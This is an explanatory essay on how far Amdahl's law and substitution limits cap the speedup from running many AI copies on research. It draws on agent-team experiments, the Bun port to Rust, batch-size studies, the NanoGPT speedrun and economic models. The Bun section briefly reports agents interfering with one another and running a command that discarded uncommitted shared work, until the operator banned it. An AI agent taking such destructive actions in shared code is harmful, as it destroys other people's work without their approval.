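The financial questions divide naturally. One agent can read the news about a merger while a second reads company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each action depends on the state left by the previous one. To make a wall, a lone agent looks up the recipe, moves the material and crafts the wall. A team split this into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, though the first two jobs didn't need separate agents.

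On average, teams performed 0.3 percent worse than a lone agent. Because the computing budget was fixed, the results show how best to use a given amount of computing, not how to finish fastest. Teams did worse on sequential tasks partly because splitting the budget left each agent with less of it for reasoning. A laboratory with spare chips could give every copy a full budget, but one short of chips faces the same trade-off as in the experiment.

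Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a lone agent once the lone agent succeeded on more than about 45 percent of tasks. This would make teams less useful on any given task as models improve, though people also give better models harder tasks. The rule fitted 94 percent of cases on two of the benchmarks, but the statistical term behind it is less certain once the researchers account for having only six kinds of task.

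The experiments tested teams of up to nine agents. One older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven. The number of turns a job took rose roughly as the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling the team more than tripled the turns. That curve comes from averages over small teams organised in quite different ways, so it is unreliable for predicting how large teams would behave.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of up to 32 agents on building web applications. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose. They call eight the efficient size, but tokens per agent is a somewhat odd measure of efficiency, because splitting a fixed job among more agents almost automatically reduces the tokens each one uses. The customer pays for total tokens, which kept rising from the smallest team to the largest. The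 minimum at eight is still informative, because beyond it total tokens grew faster than the number of agents.

Wu and colleagues then tried the "surgical team", a remedy Brooks had proposed for human programmers. Specialists work around one coordinator and speak to each other only when necessary. The team's quality and token use were comparable with those of other agent frameworks, but it took longer to finish.

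*Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) reports simulations of larger groups, with 100 and 500 agents. In one design, the extra 400 agents raised a realism score from 81.8 to 82.0 percent, while the agents became noticeably more alike. A design that preserved differences between agents gained 2.4 points. The simulations did not measure how long a shared job took, so they provide little evidence about speedup. They do support the concern that copies of one model contribute fewer independent ideas than one would expect from their number.

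### Porting Bun to Rust

In May 2026, a much larger team than any in the timed experiments finished rewriting Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. The work took 11 days and about 50 workflows, with up to 64 copies running at once, and would have cost around $165,000 at list prices.

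Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the result. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, roughly 33 times as long as the port took. That ratio isn't a speedup in Amdahl's sense, because it depends on the speed of each copy as well as the number of copies. Nobody timed one copy doing the whole port, which would be the baseline for that speedup.

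The job divided well because it had advantages that most jobs lack. The old program was a complete specification, so nobody had to decide what the new one should do. An agent could translate each file to match its original without waiting for the others. Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and agents compiled a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Because these shared decisions were written down, the 64 copies had much less to coordinate.

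Checking was easy to divide too. Bun's existing test suite had over a million checks and was written in a language the port did not affect. When the Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, the workflow sorted them by section of the program and shared them out. One copy fixed a batch, two others looked for mistakes in the fix, and a fourth applied the corrections.

Even so, the agents began interfering with each other's work about two minutes into the full translation. One agent set aside uncommitted changes in the shared code, another restored them, and then a command discarded everything uncommitted. Sumner banned the commands responsible and divided the agents among four separate versions of the code, since giving each agent its own version would have filled the disk. Disk access was another bottleneck, because one slow search could freeze the disk for minutes.

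The phases also had to happen in order. The agents needed the guide before translating, the program had to compile before it could run, and it had to run before they could test it. According to the commit log, they added nearly 800,000 lines on 4 May, the first full day of work. The version Sumner merged had about a million. The daily figure includes lines that agents later rewrote, but most of the writing evidently happened at the start, before any of the code worked. Most of the remaining time went to making it work, so writing the code instantly would have saved only a day or so.

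The work also became harder to share towards the end. In the first two days of testing on all platforms, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, too few for each of the 64 copies to have its own. Getting every test to pass took another day and a half on Linux and longer on Windows. After the merge, the team found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced and the tests had missed.

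### From five agents to thousands

Experiments with five agents can't measure the serial fractions that matter for a very large team. Amdahl's formula gives five agents a speedup of 4.8 with a serial fraction of 1 percent and 5.0 with 0.1 percent. Ordinary variation in response times would hide that difference, yet with a million agents the same change in the serial fraction raises the speedup from about 100 to about 1,000.

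Coordination overhead is even easier to miss. In the 100-day example, five workers achieve a speedup of 4.1 with the coordination term and 4.2 without it. For a thousand workers, the same term turns a speedup of nearly 20 into a slight slowdown. Someone who fitted a curve only to data from small teams could reasonably conclude that the overhead was negligible. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) propose an Amdahl-style rule for agent teams in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, but they present it as a rough design aid and say that the main open task is to test its predictions.

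The short subtasks could also make coordination look worse than it would be on longer work. A ten-second exchange of messages takes up a much larger share of the time when an agent is writing a one-minute function than when it works alone for a day. But the work of separate agents can also diverge more over a day, which may make their results slower to combine. Five agents don't need layers of management either, so we can't infer from their results how well AI systems would run an organisation of thousands.

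Mieczkowski and colleagues chose the serial fraction before any agent started, because they wrote the list of dependencies themselves. For Bun, the old program and the compiler revealed most of the dependencies as the work went on. Researchers usually have no list of dependencies, and part of their job is finding out which question has to come first.

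## Which steps of AI research must happen in order?

The best-measured dependency in AI research is inside the training run, where each update to the model has to wait for the one before. It is much harder to measure how much experiments and ideas depend on earlier ones. Some happen in order only because chips are scarce or because one person is doing all the work.

### Each update waits for the last

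A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them in steps. In each step, chips run the model on a batch of text, calculate which way to move each parameter so that the model predicts the text slightly better, and then move it. Different chips can process different parts of a batch at the same time, but the steps must happen in order because each one starts from the parameters that the last one produced.

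More chips shorten a training run mostly by allowing larger batches, so that the model needs fewer steps. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the best direction to move the parameters, which makes a longer step safe. Increasing the batch size stops helping once the estimate is accurate, because even the exact direction is only right close to the current parameters.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found a simple relation between the number of steps S and the number of training examples E that a model needs to reach a given level of performance:

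(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

Here S_min is the fewest steps that any batch size allows, and E_min is the fewest examples. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min/S_min. Because E equals the batch size B times S, the relation becomes

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

This is Amdahl's law in another notation. S_min is the serial part, and S_min × B_crit/B is the part that shrinks as the laboratory adds chips. If the original chips process a batch of size B₀, and N times as many chips process a batch of N × B₀ in the same time, the serial fraction of the original run is B₀/(B₀ + B_crit).

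Suppose S_min is 10,000 steps, B_crit is 4 million tokens, and a lab starts with enough chips for a batch of half a million tokens. The run takes 90,000 steps. Its serial fraction is 0.5/4.5, or 11 percent, so adding chips can't make it more than 9 times faster.

| Chips, relative to the start | Batch (million tokens) | Steps | Speedup | Tokens processed (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 90,000 | 1 | 45 |
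| 8 | 4 | 20,000 | 4.5 | 80 |
| 64 | 32 | 11,250 | 8.0 | 360 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 10,080 | 8.9 | 5,040 |

At the critical batch size, the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum amount of text. Increasing the number of chips from 64 to 1,000 times the original saves only another tenth of the time. The extra chips stay busy processing text that hardly improves the update, whereas the extra processors in Amdahl's setting sit idle during the serial steps. A laboratory would therefore miss the limit if it checked only how busy its chips were.

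McCandlish and colleagues derived the relation from what they called "many unfounded assumptions", but it fitted most of their experiments closely. The critical batch size varied between tasks, from 20 images for a simple image-compression model to at least 10 million observations for agents playing the game Dota 2. It also typically grew tenfold or more during a run, so training has no fixed serial fraction.

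### Longer runs and scarcer data

Later work has studied how the critical batch size changes as training runs grow. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it directly on two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They resumed training from copies of each model saved at different points, tried several batch sizes from each copy, and looked for the largest that did not harm training. In both models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or roughly 17 million tokens. The indirect estimate that McCandlish and colleagues had recommended was too low by several orders of magnitude.

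Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model with a batch size that started small and doubled twice as the critical batch size rose. The run took 43 percent fewer steps and ended with a slightly better model. If extra chips keep the time per step unchanged, this change of schedule alone makes training 1.75 times as fast.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an earlier rule, from Zhang and colleagues, in which the critical batch size grows as the 0.47th power of the number of training tokens. By this rule, a run on 100 times as much text can use a batch about 9 times as large and needs about 11 times as many steps. If the critical batch size instead plateaus, the same run needs nearly 100 times as many steps. Merrill and colleagues were unsure whether the growth they saw within a run fit this rule. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026)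 agrees with both that the amount of text affects the critical batch size much more than model size does.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training strengthens the good ones, has a similar limit. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with eight answers to each problem. The model learned about equally well per answer with batches of 64 to 1,024 problems, so the largest of these needed roughly a sixteenth as many updates as the smallest. This did not hold for batches of 2,048 and 4,096. The team adjusted only one training setting, the learning rate, as the batch grew, so better tuning might raise the limit. Reinforcement learning also has a serial step that ordinary training lacks, because the model has to write each answer one token after another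 before anyone can score it.

The limit may tighten as laboratories run short of new text and train repeatedly on the same data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that smaller batches then produce better models, even after the other settings are tuned for each batch size. The noise in small batches probably keeps the model from memorising the text. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the best batch was 64 sequences of text, compared with 512 to 2,048 in published recipes for models of similar size.

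From these results, Min estimated that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion different tokens could need more than 20 years to get close to its best performance. This extrapolates very far, since the experiments used at most 3 billion different tokens. No laboratory would train for that long; it would stop earlier, or accept a larger batch and a somewhat worse model. Changes to the method also help. Min doubled the best batch size for the two smaller models by varying how the training program cut documents into sequences and making two further adjustments.

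### The shortest possible step

Each training step also has a minimum duration, because a batch must pass forward through the model's layers one after another, and the corrections must then pass back. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, used Amdahl's law to calculate how this affects very large runs.

One estimate assumes a model with 100 blocks of layers, each needing two successive matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. It allows 9 microseconds for each multiplication, mostly for starting the calculation and passing messages between chips. A training step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips are used, so about 2.2 billion steps fit into three months. With 4 million tokens per batch and the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model that could be trained in that time would have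 around 430 trillion parameters and need about 2 × 10³¹ arithmetic operations.

Efficiency falls much earlier, at around 2 × 10²⁸ operations, because the chips spend more of their time waiting for data. That was about a hundred times the largest training run of 2024, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the industry to reach it in about three years. Past that point, adding chips still shortens a run, but less than proportionally, and near 10³¹ operations it stops helping. Developers may well run out of money first, since a run of 10³⁰ operations would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

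In this model the largest possible run grows with the square of

(batch size × time allowed) / (number of layers × delay per multiplication)

so chips and networks with a tenth of the delay would allow a run 100 times larger. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubted that anything like present technology could improve on that. They saw more room in larger batches and in models with fewer, wider layers. Their main estimate assumed that the critical batch size grows as the 1/6th power of the computing used. With a power of about 1/3, which researchers at DeepSeek had reported, the point where efficiency falls moves from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ operations.

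The newer measurements don't settle which power is right. Zhang's rule implies a power of about 0.24, between the two assumed values, if training text grows with the square root of computing. The plateau that Merrill and colleagues found is about four times the batch that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed, and would raise the final limit about 18-fold if it held for models thousands of times larger. Training repeatedly on the same text would lower the limit again. Adding more AI researchers can't shorten a given run, but researchers could shorten the next one by finding a method that works with larger batches or fewer layers.

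### Problems that may resist any method

Training steps happen in order because of the method people use, and another method might need fewer of them. But some problems may need a long sequence of steps whatever the method. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that many important machine learning problems are like this, so progress on them requires more sequential computation as well as more parallel computation.

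They illustrate this with Sudoku. Many blanks in an easy puzzle can be filled in independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others. Extra solvers therefore don't help much with a hard puzzle, even if it takes the same total work as many easy ones.

Complexity theory, the study of how the resources a problem needs grow with its size, formally defines which problems are parallel. A problem counts as parallel if it can be solved in a number of successive steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input's size, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size itself. Adding a million numbers is parallel in this sense, because processors can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds. Liu and colleagues call any problem outside this class inherently serial.

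Liu and colleagues' simplest example is Rule 110, which governs a row of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule determines each cell in a new row from the cell in the same position in the previous row and that cell's two neighbours. Nobody knows a general way to find a cell in the millionth row without working through the earlier rows more or less in order. Liu and colleagues make similar arguments about predicting the motion of many colliding bodies.

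Diffusion models produce an image by removing noise in many stages. A new proof shows that if the network inside such a model has a fixed number of layers, the model can't solve inherently serial problems, however many stages it runs. A second new proof shows that certain sequential decision problems require serial computation to solve well.

Liu and colleagues' wider claim is a hypothesis that four families of problems are inherently serial: cellular automata such as Rule 110, many-body mechanics, sequential decisions and mathematical question answering. This depends on the assumption that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time have no fast parallel method, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. At one point, Liu and colleagues describe current kinds of model as "provably incapable" of solving the general case of all four, which is a stronger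 claim than their hypothesis supports.

The definition also allows an inherently serial problem to have a large, useful parallel speedup. If a method cut a million successive steps to a thousand, the problem would still count as inherently serial if the number of steps grew as the square root of the input size. The theory covers the hardest cases and exact answers, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and a parallel method might handle most cases in practice or give a good enough approximation.

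The practical consequence for AI copies is fairly modest. A model that answers immediately passes the question through a fixed number of layers, and a thousand such answers don't add up to one long calculation. A model that writes out its reasoning can take as many successive steps as it has time for. If a research problem needs a long derivation, the laboratory needs copies that reason for longer or chips that run each step faster. Liu and colleagues recommend that hardware designers work on fast sequential processors as well as parallel ones.

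### Experiments that wait for results

Most of the required order in a research programme probably comes from experiments, but there is much less evidence about this. One detailed account is *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, written by a contestant in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. It describes about three months of work that, with contributions from others, brought the record down to 2 minutes 20 seconds.

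The contestant first tried to judge ideas in advance, but found it better to test anything plausible, having learned most from working out why a test had failed or succeeded. For one improvement, the contestant began by studying how the model predicted a repeated web address. This revealed how the last layer worked, and the contestant then let the finished model use text from further back than it had during training.

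Waiting for such lessons takes little time in the speedrun because each test lasts only minutes. A hundred dependent tests of three minutes each take five hours of chip time, while three dependent runs of three months each take nine months. The length of each experiment can matter much more than the number of experiments in the chain, so running smaller experiments is one of the most direct ways to reduce the total time.

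Smaller experiments help only if their results hold at full size. Merrill and colleagues found similar patterns in their two models, which suggests that a laboratory can use small runs to choose batch sizes for a large one. Other findings transfer less well. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes in an analysis of the speedrun that the largest efficiency gains in earlier research came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Researchers who tested only small models would underrate those innovations and overrate tricks that fail on larger models.

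Laboratories usually test at small scale before they commit to a large run, mainly because large runs are expensive. With unlimited chips, a laboratory could train full-size versions of every candidate at the same time and keep the best. When chips are scarce, the small tests have to come first, even if AI labor is cheap.

Running the next experiment for every possible result of the last one, before that result is known, soon requires a very large number of experiments. If every experiment has two possible results and each result calls for a different next experiment, running a ten-step chain all at once takes 1,023 experiments. With ten possible results at each step, it takes more than a billion.

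Predicting results well lets researchers start later experiments early, with far fewer runs than it would take to cover every possible outcome. If they predict each result correctly 90 percent of the time, they could start ten experiments at once, each designed as if the earlier predictions were right. On average about 6.5 of the ten would have the right design, so a long chain would go about 6.5 times faster and waste about a third of the runs. Predicting further ahead would bring the speedup closer to 10 but never above it. In general the limit is 1 divided by the share of results that researchers predict wrongly, so that share acts as Amdahl's serial fraction. This assumes that all results are equally predictable, but the results that matter most are probably the ones that nobody expected.

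### Do ideas build on one another?

Many researchers could in principle have found a field's improvements at the same time if the improvements are separable, meaning each works with or without the others, but not if each depends on the last. The NanoGPT speedrun is a good place to check which is the case, because the organisers keep the code for every record.

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR used an AI coding assistant to sort the records by where each idea came from. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, ideas adapted from existing work by 3.0, and ideas invented during the contest by 1.6. Multiplied together, these factors roughly equal the total speedup.

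The large share of imported ideas suggests that contestants could have made much of the progress in parallel, since researchers elsewhere had already developed those ideas. Some imports had to wait for outside work. One record gained 30 percent by adopting FlexAttention, which was newly released software. Invention became more common as the obvious imports ran out. Only one of the first 20 records introduced a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones.

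The origin of an improvement alone doesn't show whether it needed another improvement. A direct test would add each improvement to the original program separately, and then add them in combination. If one change makes training 1.5 times faster by itself and another makes it 1.25 times faster, separable changes should together make it about 1.9 times faster. If the second does nothing without the first, either it had to come later or somebody had to try both together.

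METR did not rerun the records in this way. Testing every pair would take 2,926 runs. Even if each lasted the full 45 minutes, renting the chips would cost only about $60,000 at the 2024 price that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph quote. Repeating runs and retuning the settings would add to that.

Min's experiments on repeated data happen to include two small tests of this kind. Both tests measure gains as reductions in loss, a score for the model's prediction errors, so separable gains should roughly add up.

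| Changes | First alone | Second alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller batch; recutting documents on each pass | 0.147 | 0.060 | 0.207 | 0.153 |
| One shared table for input and output words; a penalty on large values in the word tables | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.034 |

Neither pair was separable. The first two changes overlap, probably because both discourage memorisation, so once one is in place the other adds little. Researchers could have found them at the same time, but the combined gain would have been smaller than the sum of the separate gains. In the second pair, sharing the table does almost nothing alone but more than doubles the gain from the penalty. A researcher who tested sharing before adding the penalty would probably have dropped it.

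A team can find out in one round whether two changes affect each other by testing all four combinations at once, so parallel tests can replace some sequential ones. Testing every combination becomes impractical with many changes, since 77 changes have about 10²³ combinations. Researchers who could predict which changes affect each other would need to test only a tiny fraction of them.

The speedrun also includes improvements that depend on an earlier one. In late 2024 contestants introduced Muon, a new method of updating the parameters that was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2. One later change replaced a calculation inside Muon with a more accurate one, and another made a matrix multiplication inside it faster. Both changes required Muon, but they could have been developed in parallel.

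If most of the record looks like this, the critical path is much shorter than the list of records. If the longest chain of dependent improvements contained 10 of the 77, and each took equally long to find, a large enough team could have made 22 months of progress in under three months. Nobody seems to have measured the real chain. The test would also miss dependence between ideas, because a change may work on the original program even though nobody would have thought of it without the lessons of earlier attempts.

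Some of the delay was not caused by steps having to wait for earlier ones. The contestant who wrote the account of the three months' work came up with most of the improvements in spare time, outside a job in another field. METR counted four records that credit an AI agent alongside a human. One of the agents discovered that the program had not been applying one of its settings. People had overlooked this fault for months, though anyone who checked could have found it earlier.

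## Does the limit soften when one kind of work can replace another?

Amdahl's formula assumes that a job needs a fixed amount of every step, but laboratories can often do more of one kind of work to reduce the need for another. If human reviewers are scarce, for example, AI copies can write simpler code with more automatic tests, so that each review takes less time. This kind of substitution raises the limit on the speedup, and if the substitution is easy enough, the limit disappears. Most economic evidence suggests that substitution in ordinary production is not that easy. In AI research, the limit depends heavily on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, which nobody has reliably estimated.

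### Averaging the tasks

Economists describe partial substitution with a constant-elasticity production function, in which total output is a kind of average of the outputs of separate tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how strongly the lowest outputs pull the average down.

Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, and output at one rises from 1 to 100 while the other stays at 1. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0, total output stays at 1, because the task with less output limits the total. Total output rises to 1.98 if σ is 0.5 and to 10 if σ is 1. As σ grows without limit, the total approaches the ordinary average, 50.5.

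If one kind of work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, a cost-conscious laboratory would use about σ percent more of it relative to the other, where σ is the elasticity.

For many equally important tasks, where r is the output of each,

total output = (average of r^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

To find the ceiling, start with one unit of labor spread evenly, so that every r is 1 and total output is 1. Now let AI make a share p of the tasks free, so that their output is unlimited. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, and the free tasks add nothing to the average. If all the labor moves to the remaining tasks, each of them gets 1/(1 − p) units. The average becomes

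(1 − p) × (1/(1 − p))^((σ − 1)/σ) = (1 − p)^(1/σ)

and raising this to the power σ/(σ − 1) gives

ceiling = (1 − p)^(−1/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0, the limit is Amdahl's 1/(1 − p). Tadepalli (2026) proves the same result in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* for a model of AI research in which people do whatever AI can't.

If labor can't move, each remaining task still gets one unit. The average is then 1 − p, and the ceiling is only (1 − p)^(−σ/(1 − σ)). With 5 percent of tasks left over, the two ceilings are:

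| σ | Labor moves to the remaining tasks | Labor stays where it was |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 (no gain) |
| 0.3 | 72 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 20 |
| 0.61 | about 2,200 | 108 |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Moving the workers AI replaces into the remaining work multiplies the ceiling on output by 1/(1 − p), whatever the elasticity of substitution σ is. Suppose 5 of a laboratory's 100 people review results, and AI takes over the other 95 jobs, so p is 0.95. When σ is 0, output can rise twentyfold if the 95 can become reviewers, but otherwise it can't rise at all, because the same five people still review everything. Amdahl's formula implicitly assumes this move, since a lone worker who finishes the fast steps early goes straight on to the slow ones.

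The higher ceilings also require that people can split the remaining tasks among themselves. If those tasks are experiments that each depend on the one before and already run day and night, the right-hand column applies.

### How abundant AI labor has to be

AI may only make its share of the tasks faster, not free. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives a formula for this case. If a share p of the effort goes to tasks that become k times faster, and the laboratory reallocates its effort in response, then

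speedup = ((1 − p) + p/k^(1 − σ))^(−1/(1 − σ))

With σ at 0, this is the general form of Amdahl's law. With p at 95 percent, it gives:

| How much faster AI makes its tasks | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| 100 times | 17 | 48 | 79 |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 | 156 | 708 |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 | 385 | about 500,000 |

At a tenfold improvement, σ hardly matters. A laboratory at that stage would struggle to tell from its own progress whether it faced a ceiling of 20, a ceiling of 400 or no ceiling.

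Tadepalli adds that research output can't exceed the total supply of labor, human and artificial, measured in human researchers. If AI does the work of 100 times the human staff, the laboratory's output is at most 101 times what the staff could do alone, even if the formula puts the ceiling at 2,200. He tested values of σ from 0 to 0.83 in simulations of whether AI progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Learning σ exactly would remove only about 2 percent of the uncertainty about the answer, probably because slow growth in the supply of AI labor was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the simulations. The model leaves out the chips that experiments need.

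### Benjamin Jones on research and development

In Benjamin Jones's model, how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back overall progress. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress it can.

Jones sets σ at 0.5 in his main examples. He bases this on his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. That work compared the people on research teams, so it may not show how well machines can substitute for people.

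Jones sets the machines' starting share at about a third, the share of research and development spending that goes to things other than labor. The last column of the table gives his results, and the other columns apply his formula with a lower σ.

| What AI achieves | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.3 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited productivity at half of the machines' present tasks | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.44 |
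| Unlimited productivity at all of the machines' present tasks | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| The same, plus a quarter of the tasks people do now | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| The same, plus 90 percent of the tasks people do now | 15 | 48 | 225 |

The first row allows for the fact that much of the non-labor budget pays for buildings, microscopes and other things that AI doesn't replace.

Taking over more tasks matters far more than AI getting better at the ones it already does. For a tenfold acceleration at σ = 0.5, AI has to take over at least about half of the tasks that people do now, however good it is at them. At 60 percent, machines must also become roughly 100 times as productive, while at 80 percent, about 10 times is enough. Jones expects much more room for acceleration in pure mathematics or software than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments make up a large part of the work.

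Jones describes Amdahl's law as the case where σ = 0.5. This is correct if effort stays where it was, as the right-hand column of the first table shows. But in his model the budget moves to the remaining tasks, which squares the ceiling. His main examples therefore have a considerably higher ceiling than Amdahl's law allows.

He also argues from experience that bottlenecks are strong. His computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence against a σ well above 1. Suppose such calculations once took 5 percent of economists' effort and became a million times faster. With σ at 1.5, research would have become about 2,600 times faster, which plainly did not happen. With σ at 1, it would have become only twice as fast, and with σ at 0.5, about 11 percent faster. It would be hard to tell those last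 two cases apart from the history of economics.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) apply the same kind of model to the American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They call tasks "weak links" when σ is below 1, because the scarcest tasks then limit total output.

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3, the average in a survey of published estimates for capital and labor. Other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. They treat all of these as upper bounds because firms can also change which tasks they give to machines, which makes capital and labor look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks themselves are. They also note that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent even though computing power grew enormously, as expected if σ is below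 1.

Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP. If AI did everything software does now, but with unlimited productivity, GDP would rise by about 1 percent at σ = 0.3 and 2 percent at σ = 0.5. If AI did the same for all cognitive work, assumed to be a third of GDP, the increase would be a little under 20 percent at σ = 0.3 and 50 percent at σ = 0.5.

These calculations are based on everyone staying in their old jobs. If the cognitive workers instead moved into the jobs people still do, and performed them as well as the workers already there, the number of workers in those jobs would double and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48 percent. The actual gain would probably fall between these two cases, since a programmer needs time to retrain as an electrician.

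So far the set of automated tasks has been fixed, but historically it has kept growing, and most of the gains came from that. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would have been lost. They then simulate a future in which automation speeds up research, and research speeds up automation:

- If machines improve relative to people at the rate seen across American business, economic growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on the old trend.
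- If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. Income in the model becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

In the slow case, the economy follows almost the same path for 75 years whether or not AI eventually takes over every task, because a permanent bottleneck has little effect until the economy gets close to it.

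Both the estimates and the simulations are preliminary, and they rely on an unusual measure of automation. The two economists asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in each industry and say which ones machines performed in each decade. They calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across American business. If automation proceeded at half the measured rate, that figure falls to 0.1 points. The estimates also describe American business as a whole, so they are weak evidence about the value of σ inside an AI laboratory.

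### When chips are the scarce input

AI research needs computing power as well as labor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes compute for experiments, for running AI workers and for training new models, and treats a shortage of any of these, or of human labor, as a possible bottleneck. The compute-bottleneck objection to a software intelligence explosion is mainly about experiments. If research labor can't replace experiments, a fixed stock of chips limits progress however many AI researchers there are.

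The version of the earlier formula without reallocation applies here, because labor becomes unlimited while the research chips are already running experiments and have no better use. Suppose a laboratory spends equal amounts on researchers and research compute. With unlimited labor, its research could go at most 1.35 times as fast if σ is 0.3, twice as fast if it is 0.5, and 8 times as fast if it is 0.75. At 0.9 the limit is 512 times, and at 1 there is no limit. The whole objection therefore depends on the value of σ, which would have to be known quite precisely.

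Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily compute and staff can replace each other. They looked at how four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek) changed their mix of the two as the price of compute changed relative to wages. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

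| What counts as the second input | Estimate of σ | Standard error, allowing for poor data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw research compute | 2.58 | 0.66 |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.42 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By one estimate, labor can easily replace compute, but by the other, it can't replace experiments at all. Noise doesn't explain the gap, because the 95 percent range around each estimate excludes 1.

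The two estimates disagree because calculations became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the largest models need a hundred times as many calculations, an experiment at a given fraction of the largest model's size costs ten times as much. Over the period, the companies shifted their spending from staff towards compute. If compute is measured in calculations, they spent a larger share on something that had become cheaper, which suggests they were using it to replace staff and points to a σ above 1. If it is measured in experiments, they spent a larger share on something that had become more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it and points to a σ below 1.

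The right version depends on how large experiments have to be. If tests on small models are informative enough, researchers can take advantage of cheap compute. If they need to test near full size, the cost of an experiment rises with each generation of models. Better algorithms don't help in that case, because they improve the experiments and the largest models in the same proportion.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two. They note that the raw-compute version rests on better data, but that if it were correct, adding the size of the largest models should not have changed its result. For the experiment version, they lacked better figures and assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, so the estimate can't show how companies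 responded when that number changed. They acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

The other data are also rough. The staff counts include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

### Why past data may not settle it

Tom Davidson of Forethought sets out the compute-bottleneck objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) but doubts that past data can settle it. The main estimate he discusses comes from manufacturing plants, which may be a poor guide to AI research. Such data also cover fairly modest changes in the balance between workers and machines, whereas AI could multiply research labor many thousands of times. AI researchers could also become more capable, for instance by choosing better experiments, which a count of workers doesn't capture.

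Whitfill and Wu's data don't remove these doubts. They assumed that AI contributed no research labor before 2025, and their model treats all labor as equally good. Their estimates therefore describe how human researchers share chips, not what would happen if the researchers were AI systems.

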